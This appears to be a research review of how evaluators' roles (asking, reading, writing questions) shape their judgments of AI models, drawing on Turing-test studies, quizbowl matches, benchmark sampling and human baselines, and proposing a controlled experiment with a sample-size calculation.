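In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had 111 undergraduates take part in 616 text conversations of up to five minutes. In each one, an asker questioned a single answerer and then decided whether it was a person or an AI. The answerer was another student in 221 conversations and an AI in 395. Most of the AI answerers were GPT-4o, given one of nine prompts on how to behave. The others were ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

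Another 50 people from the same student population each read 50 of the transcripts and had to make the same decision. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts.

| Judge | Right overall | Right when the answerer was a person | Right when the answerer was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Readers | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 25% |

The four-point gap between askers and readers was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), but this doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests that askers could truly be anywhere from about 5 points worse than readers to 13 points better. GPT-4o did significantly worse than both groups (p < 0.001).

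The overall figures also depend on how many of the answerers were AI systems. Because 64% were, somebody who always said "AI" would have been right as often as the askers. GPT-4o did badly partly because it called 81% of the answerers human. The figures in the table imply that if half the answerers had been people, askers would have been right about 66% of the time, readers 63% and GPT-4o 59%.

Readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. But when GPT-4o was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, they judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human.

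An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that askers were right 64.8% of the time and readers 48.6%. However, the askers came from social media, while the 109 readers were psychology students earning course credit. The gap shrank when both groups came from the same student population, so much of it may have been due to who the readers were.

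Even in the later study, readers differed from askers in ways other than their lack of control. Askers could see how long each reply took and played the human answerer in some rounds. Readers judged 50 conversations in a row, which could have tired them or helped them notice patterns, although their accuracy did not improve as they went along.

### What asking gains and what it costs

An asker can choose questions that help distinguish people from models. Suppose nine in ten people and nine in ten models give a plausible answer to "How was your weekend?" A plausible answer wouldn't help the asker tell which one is replying. But if a line of random letters confuses 80% of people and only 40% of models, a confused reply would raise the chance that the answerer is a person from 50% to 67%. Someone who only reads the transcript may realise that this would be a good test, but can't try it.

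Askers can also be misled by their own choice of questions, like the interviewers who chose questions to fit the trait they were testing for. Someone who believes that only people can talk convincingly about feelings will ask about feelings, and a model that writes well about them will pass. People who read the transcript see only the answers to those questions, so they can be misled in the same way. Comparing askers with readers therefore can't show how much a poor choice of questions distorts judgments, because it affects both groups. The comparison can show whether having asked the questions helps or hinders interpreting the answers, and among these students it seems to have made little difference.

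Readers may even benefit from the asker's control of the conversation. In the 2024 study, they judged shorter transcripts more accurately. Rathi and colleagues suggest that askers ended a conversation once they felt sure, so short transcripts were more likely to contain a giveaway.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first reported in 2025) provides the best evidence on which questions work. Askers chatted with a person and an AI side by side and had to pick the person. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers completed 1,023 five-minute games. A further 205 online workers later played 396 games lasting 15 minutes. In some games, a "persona" prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows how often askers picked the AI as the human.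 Guessing would give 50%.

| AI answerer | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Most askers did not probe very hard. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Askers were right most often when they said something strange, such as typing nonsense, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. They tended to be right least often when they asked about the weather or human experiences.

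Jones and Bergen point out that the unusual approaches may not have caused the better results, because skilled askers may have been more likely to use them. Undergraduates were also more accurate than online workers with every strategy but one, so accuracy seems to have depended on the asker as well as the strategy.

The askers missed evidence that was present even in ordinary small talk. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text, on 557 pairs of these conversations. They had no control over the questions. GPTZero picked the conversation with the human answerer 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. The human judges, who were apparently the original askers, were right 55% of the time.

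This suggests that the askers' main problem was interpreting the answers. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have had an unfair advantage, since they are newer than the models they judged and their training data may have included text by those models. The persona prompt also reduced their accuracy, much as it did people's. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59%, and the human judges fell from 69% to 40%.

### Spotting a machine and judging its ability

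A model's success in a Turing test is a poor guide to its capability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which can do almost nothing except chat. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any more knowledgeable.

Askers sometimes treated weakness as a sign of humanity, and they were often right. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged someone human for not knowing something any AI should know. Some askers judged the chatbot ELIZA human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". An asker could therefore mistake a model for a person and still have a good idea of what models can do.

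*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) comes a little closer to comparing judgments of quality. It used 1,920 conversations in which people role-played an emotional situation with one of four older chatbots and then rated the chatbot. Later, 441 other people read the conversations and rated the chatbots too. The two sets of ratings for individual conversations correlated at only 0.32, and the readers' ratings showed fewer clear differences between the chatbots.

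The low correlation between readers' and chatters' ratings doesn't show which group judged better, because there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with. The researchers conclude that readers miss subtleties that people notice when they chat. They may be right, but readers also barely agreed with one another, which would lower the correlation even if they noticed everything the chatters did. When GPT-4 read the same conversations, its ratings matched the chatters' more closely, with a correlation of 0.58, so the transcripts contained a good deal of what the chatters had responded to.

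### A person pretending to be a machine

Turing (1950) noticed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that his test was one-sided. He wrote that a man pretending to be the machine "would clearly make a very poor showing", because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He also raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, and called it "a very strong one".

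Nobody would conclude from the man's failure that he can't think. A machine's failure to pass for a person likewise shows that it is different, but not that it is less able. Success is more informative, because the machine has managed something that comes naturally to its opponent. The same caution applies to any test made up of things people happen to find easy, but it matters less when the task is useful in itself. A model's failure to fix a faulty program matters whether or not a person would have failed in the same way, because the program stays broken.

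Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, extend the test so that any system can take any role. System A passes against system B if B, acting as the asker, can't reliably tell A imitating B from another copy of B. Formally, for some small margin *ε*:

P(B identifies the answerer correctly) ≤ 1/2 + *ε*

The roles can then be swapped, and A may pass against B even though B fails against A. One of their examples shows how much an asker's private knowledge can matter. Suppose every copy of B knows a password, so B can unmask any imitator, however capable, by asking for it. If A can question a copy of B before the test, it can learn the password and imitate B perfectly, so its earlier failures would have shown only that it hadn't had that chance.

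A trial with nine language models produced a ranking consistent with standard benchmarks. The models asked more questions about science, mathematics and logic than people do in ordinary Turing tests.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, placed 17 people and 19 language models in group chats of four. After three minutes, people and models alike had to say who was human. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people. Nobody had sole control of the questions, but here too the judgments concerned only who was human.

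### When a model writes the questions

Models can also set the tasks. For *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected undergraduate game-theory problems from courses at five US universities and had GPT-5 write others. A different model rewrote all the problems in a uniform style, so that judges would have to go by the content. The 67 judges, whom the researchers call experts, were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each saw 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every one they correctly attributed to a person or to GPT-5.

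The judges had to decide whether a human or GPT-5 had written each problem. On average they got 50.9% right, and their individual scores were spread much as if they had all been guessing. They mistook 55% of GPT-5's problems for human work and 43% of the human problems for GPT-5's.

The researchers argue that the judges could detect a difference as a group. They shuffled the labels on the problems thousands of times, and only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the judges' 2,680 answers as well as the true labels did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shuffled labels matched 48.8% of the answers on average, not 50%. The judges got 50.9% of the answers right, and people tossing coins would do at least that well about 18% of the time. GPT-5 had written some of its problems from a short prompt and others from a long one, and neither set showed a significant difference when analysed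 separately.

The evidence that the problems themselves differed is stronger. A simple statistical program that used features such as word counts identified the source of 67% to 70% of problems it had not been trained on. The human problems needed more reasoning for their length, with 2.3 words of solution per word of problem, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 for GPT-5's. Judges' accuracy also rose slightly, to 53.4%, when they could see solutions and felt at least moderately confident.

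The judges did not rate how good the problems were or how much their writers knew. None of these studies had a model set questions for people and then asked anyone to rate how much each side knew. An untested prediction is that readers would overrate a model that writes hard questions if they judged it the way observers judged the questioners in the quiz game.

### Quiz matches between people and machines

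In a quiz match, people and a machine answer questions that neither wrote, so neither side has the questioner's advantage. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes quizbowl matches at the University of Maryland. Each question starts with obscure clues and gets easier, and players can buzz in as soon as they think they know the answer.

In 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the university's system, QANTA, by 190 points to 160. QANTA was at least as quick and accurate as the champions on plain facts, such as the melting point of an element, but had more trouble linking cryptic clues. One of the champions guessed that people would have won about 60% of rematches. More recently, the system got 70% of a set of questions right, while people got about 55%. In a demonstration match against three former students of its developer, Jordan Boyd-Graber, it led 475 to 185.

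Whoever writes the questions can favour one side. Boyd-Graber often has students write questions that exploit AI's weaknesses. Some are about things too recent to be in the system's training data, such as the title of a book that came out last week. Others require common sense to fill in what is left unsaid. Carroll reports that computers are catching up even on questions designed to favour people. A quiz on melting points and birth dates would favour the machine, much as arithmetic would in Turing's reversed game.

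In later games, Boyd-Graber's group put people and AI on the same team. On bonus questions, the people and the AI answered separately and compared answers, and then the people made the final choice. Sometimes they kept a wrong answer because the AI gave no convincing argument for its correct one. At other times they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The researchers concluded that people trusted themselves less than they should have. Making the final choice did not stop these players from overrating the AI.

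## How can evaluators correct for their role, and how could the effect be tested directly?

The quizbowl players overrated the AI even though neither side had written the questions, so having someone else write the questions can't correct every misjudgment. Each remedy below addresses a particular distortion.

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Draw tasks at random from a stated population | Unusual tasks stand in for ordinary ones | Experiments on people's confidence in their own knowledge |
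| Have someone other than the judge write the tasks | Judges ask only about what they know or expect | Quiz-game experiments, with mixed results |
| Record discarded questions | A few selected failures look typical | Worked examples, not experiments |
| Write down predictions before seeing answers | People decide afterwards what they had expected | Studies that used predictions to measure errors, not to prevent them |
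| Audit failures and a sample of successes | Marking mistakes count for or against the model | Audits that found mistakes of both kinds |
| Report effort and attempts | A half-hearted test looks like the model's limit | Experiments in which more computing raised some scores |
| Test people who did not write the questions | Authors seem to know every answer | Studies that collected such results, but not their effect on opinions |

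Most of this evidence shows that a remedy changes a score or exposes an error, but not that evaluators form more accurate opinions. The "black box" design did change people's decisions about an AI, but it corrects for human projection rather than for the effect of controlling the questions.

### Drawing tasks from a stated population

The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained in the 1940s that researchers chose the people they studied carefully but generalised freely from tasks they had invented. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004), Brunswik preferred to define a population of situations and sample from it at random. In one study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations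 that nobody had selected for their interest. A company could similarly test a model on tasks drawn at random from a month of its real work.

Research on overconfidence suggests that how questions are chosen matters. People answering questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies. Several studies found that this overconfidence shrank or disappeared when researchers drew the questions at random. Critics replied that the random questions were simply easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed the data in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) and found a difference between random and hand-picked questions that difficulty alone did not explain.

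One possible reason is that people rely on rules of thumb. If a rule gives the correct answer for 80% of all pairs of countries, someone who uses it is right to be 80% confident. But a setter who likes surprising answers may pick pairs for which the rule works only 60% of the time, and that person then looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. These studies measured people's confidence in their own answers, so they don't show that random questions improve judgments of a model.

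Few benchmark authors draw tasks this way. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling, taking tasks that were easy to obtain. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the population into categories and draw from each.

Random sampling requires a list to draw from, and *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) warns that no sample size can make up for a biased list. A log of past chatbot requests, for example, leaves out whatever users assumed the chatbot couldn't do.

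Random samples can also miss rare but dangerous failures. If one request in 10,000 causes such a failure, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of including no such requests. A tester would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that causes the failure.

Stratified sampling helps if the tester knows where to look. Suppose all the dangerous cases involve chemistry, chemistry makes up 1% of requests, and the model fails 1% of chemistry requests. A tester who draws 500 chemistry requests then has a more than 99% chance of seeing a failure. Multiplying the chemistry failure rate by chemistry's share of requests gives the overall failure rate, 1 in 10,000. If nobody knows which category is dangerous, red-teamers still have to search for failures by hand, and they should report what they find separately from any estimate of the failure rate.

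### Letting someone else write the tasks

Having an outsider write the questions can prevent judges from testing only what they know or expect. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends keeping tasks private and having an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. But the quiz-game experiments suggest that people also need to know in advance that somebody else supplied the questions, since learning this afterwards helped less or not at all.

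The main drawback of using someone else's questions is that they may not be relevant to the evaluator's work. A lawyer who wants help with leases learns little from a stranger's questions about patents. As a compromise, the lawyer could describe the work and let a colleague choose test cases from old files.

The two of them should also agree on what they are testing before they start. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) argues that many evaluations, from automated benchmarks to red-teaming, fail at this step. A tester who hasn't decided whether a question tests chemistry or following instructions can use a wrong answer as evidence of weakness in either.

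### Keeping records

A record of discarded questions lets readers calculate how much selection changed the score. Published questions could end up in a later model's training data, but the author can publish just the number tried, the number kept and the rule for choosing which to keep. In informal testing, even the number tried is hard to define, because a tester who rewords a prompt five times may count it as one question or five.

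Writing down predictions takes little time. Vafa and colleagues collected 15 pairs of before-and-after predictions from each participant, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. If an evaluator predicts 80 out of 100 and later remembers having expected 60, the written record will show the mistake.

A prediction alone doesn't correct a mistaken belief, though. The programmers in METR's trial made predictions and still misjudged the time AI had saved them, because nothing showed them they were wrong. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates. Evaluators therefore need to compare their predictions with results, preferably many times.

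Reporting effort and attempts takes little time, but making enough attempts can be expensive. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that researchers had not repeated 66.6% of the evaluations it examined, so a lucky or unlucky run could have affected the published score. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The differences reported in the other papers may be real, but readers can't tell which ones are too small to trust.

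### Auditing successes as well as failures

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers sort a model's failures into categories and report how common each is. But checking only the failures can never lower a score. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 tasks. An auditor checks all 100 failures and finds that 30 were correct, which raises the score from 90% to 93%. If 45 of the 900 passes were bad work that the tests didn't catch, the true score is 88.5%, and the audit has made the estimate less accurate.

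Checking all 900 passes would take nine times as much work as checking the failures. Checking a random sample of 100 would take about the same amount of work as checking the failures, and should turn up about five bad passes. From five in 100, the auditor could conclude that between 15 and 101 of the 900 passes were bad, which puts the true score between about 83% and 92%. The range is wide, but it includes the correct score, which is below 93%.

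### Testing people who did not write the questions

If nobody measures how people do on a test, readers may assume that people would do well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Readers could easily make this mistake with Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists.

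A human baseline, which measures how people do on the same test, corrects for the evaluator's role only if the people taking the test didn't write it. For *GAIN* (2026), a test of how models decide when a rule conflicts with a goal, researchers recruited workers who hadn't helped check the questions. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios, making 8,400 decisions in total. They read the same instructions as the models, and only the way they gave their answers was different.

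Such baselines are rarer for long tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents, and two people other than the authors attempted each task for up to about four hours. On most tasks the model scored below the better of the two human attempts, but neither side was consistently ahead. The people could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, so the comparison doesn't show what people can do unaided.

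The author's choice of statistic also affects how capable people appear. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem by online volunteers, because many volunteers seemed to make little effort. If 8 of 20 people solve a problem marked right or wrong, the average human score is 40%, but the 80th percentile is 100%. Both figures are defensible, as long as readers know which one is being reported.

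*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to justify an unusual choice of statistic. It also asks them to state how many people took the test, how participants were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

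Good human baselines take a lot of time. If five specialists each spent half an hour on every question in a 2,500-question exam, they would need 6,250 hours in total. Deciding who should take the test is also hard. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which suits a test of general reasoning. But that sample would score close to zero on graduate-level chemistry, so almost any model would look excellent by comparison.

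### Giving people and machines a fair test

Even with the right people, a comparison can mislead if the two sides face different obstacles. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a lesson from research on infants. Babies drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float. Their clumsy hands had hidden what they knew. Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

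- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a machine mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the machine look through a simulated human eye, the changes needed to fool it were large enough to fool people who saw the picture briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some machines label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
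- **Use different materials for each.** People recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit machines, the machines failed suddenly too.

The last example involves the same problem as a quiz whose author chose the questions with only one kind of answerer in mind.

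A fair test can also confirm a weakness. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks, all now old, to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks could learn to tell whether shapes touched, but they did little better than chance at telling whether shapes matched, which people find trivial. Neither blurry vision nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the failure.

### Lampinen's study of nested sentences

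Andrew Lampinen's 2023 study, in which a few examples changed the result, shows how much unequal preparation can matter. It concerned sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." A reader has to match "holds" with "man" while remembering that "keys" needs "are".

The human results came from an experiment in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one Italian psychology students watched sentences appear one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each student did two sessions of 270 sentences. They received instructions, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and learned after every sentence whether they had been right. They did better than chance even on the hardest sentences.

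In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) then tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on similar sentences in English. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct verb form, such as "holds", than to the wrong one, "hold". The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when it came straight after its noun. With three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", the models did worse than chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the nouns around it were plural. The researchers concluded that the models had a basic shortcoming in handling nested structure.

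The models had received no instructions, practice or feedback. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that Lampinen gave a later model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, despite their practice, they seemed to do little better than chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure. Their good average partly reflected what they had learned during the experiment.

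Chinchilla is also a more capable model than GPT-2, which could explain some of the improvement. But the much larger GPT-3 had also failed to beat chance in the same condition, so size alone is probably not the reason. The human and model tests also still differed. The students read Italian at a fixed speed and looked for mistakes, while the models processed English and compared two verbs, so the study doesn't settle whether people or models are better at such sentences. It does undermine the conclusion that the models had a basic limit that people lack.

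The form of the question can hide ability as well. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways to test whether a model can distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied". A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that more demanding formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, most of all for smaller models. An evaluator who uses a demanding format may therefore exaggerate the gap between a small model and a large one.

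Examples given as extra help may teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already had. A model that needs five examples will also disappoint users who give it none. Evaluators can deal with both problems by reporting the score with and without help.

### An experiment on control itself

Fairer tests don't show whether control over the questions makes people misjudge models in the first place. An experiment could find out by giving people different amounts of control over the same conversation. Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups:

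- **Writers** compose ten questions with correct answers and put the questions to a model.
- **Askers** put a writer's questions to the model.
- **Readers** only read the transcript.

Participants would then predict how many of 100 unseen tasks the model gets right. The researchers would draw these tasks from a stated population, show all participants the same few examples and use the same 100 tasks throughout. Participants would also make a prediction before the conversation, as in the study by Vafa and colleagues, so the researchers could see how the conversation changed their predictions.

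The error is the prediction minus the model's actual score, keeping the plus or minus sign. If the model scores 70 and three people predict 50, 70 and 90, their errors are −20, 0 and +20. The average is 0, so the group has no tendency to overestimate or underestimate, although two of its members are off by 20 points. Ignoring the signs would give an average error of about 13 and hide the difference between this group and one that always guesses too low.

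The experiment would match each writer with one asker and one reader, who see the same questions, replies and correct answers. Any difference between the groups must then come from their roles, whereas without matching, writers might give lower estimates than readers just because they had seen harder questions. A model may answer the same question differently the second time, so the software would show each asker the replies that their matched writer received.

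Comparing writers with askers shows the effect of having written the questions, including the effect of remembering which topics they avoided. Comparing askers with readers shows the effect of putting questions to the model without having chosen them.

In half of these matched sets, a person would answer instead of a model, and participants would know which. This would show whether any effect is specific to AI. The human answerers would take the same 100 tasks, and the researchers should choose tasks on which people and the model have similar average scores. Otherwise, if the model scored 95, participants could overestimate its score by only 5 points but underestimate it by many more.

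### How many people the experiment needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or 6 points, between writers and readers. For a standard 5% significance test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the number per group is:

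*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

The 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. With 175 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the observed difference has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true difference is 6 points, the observed difference would exceed 4.2 about 80% of the time.

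Three roles and two kinds of answerer make six groups of 175, or 1,050 participants, plus the human answerers. Paying the participants $12.50 an hour, the rate Vafa and colleagues used, would cost about $6,600 if each took half an hour. Matching might reduce the number needed, because people who see the same transcript will probably make similar predictions. If those predictions correlated at 0.3, about 122 participants per group would be enough.

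Other comparisons need more people. Researchers would need about 350 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect of control between human and AI answerers, and four times as many to detect a difference half as large.

### What the results would mean

The table shows some possible average predictions for a model that scores 70.

| Writers | Askers | Readers | Likely explanation |
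|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 69 | 70 | Composing the questions makes people underestimate the model |
| 61 | 60 | 70 | Putting questions to the model lowers estimates, whoever wrote them |
| 70 | 62 | 61 | Writers judge better than the others, perhaps because they know what they left out |
| 60 | 61 | 60 | The questions or people's earlier beliefs mislead everyone equally |

The first row would support the claim that control causes misjudgment. An average rating of 80 from writers and 70 from readers would also support it, though control would then lead to overestimation. The third row would count against the claim and resemble the original quiz game, in which questioners gave the most accurate ratings. In the last row, people misjudge the model, but not because of control.

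A difference that isn't statistically significant would not by itself refute the claim. The researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter, then check whether the results rule it out. If writers and readers gave the same average prediction, a study with 175 people per group would rule out an effect larger than about 4 points in either direction. The researchers should also name the comparison between writers and readers as the main test beforehand, so that they can't pick whichever pair of groups happens to differ.

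As in the Turing-test studies, comparing writers with readers can't show how much the writers' choice of questions misleads both groups. To measure this, the researchers could add a group that reads the model's answers to ten questions drawn at random from the same population as the 100 tasks. If this group predicted 70 successes and the readers of writers' questions predicted 60, the choice of questions would account for the difference. Another group of writers could see a count of the model's successes and failures before predicting, which would test whether keeping a record improves judgment.
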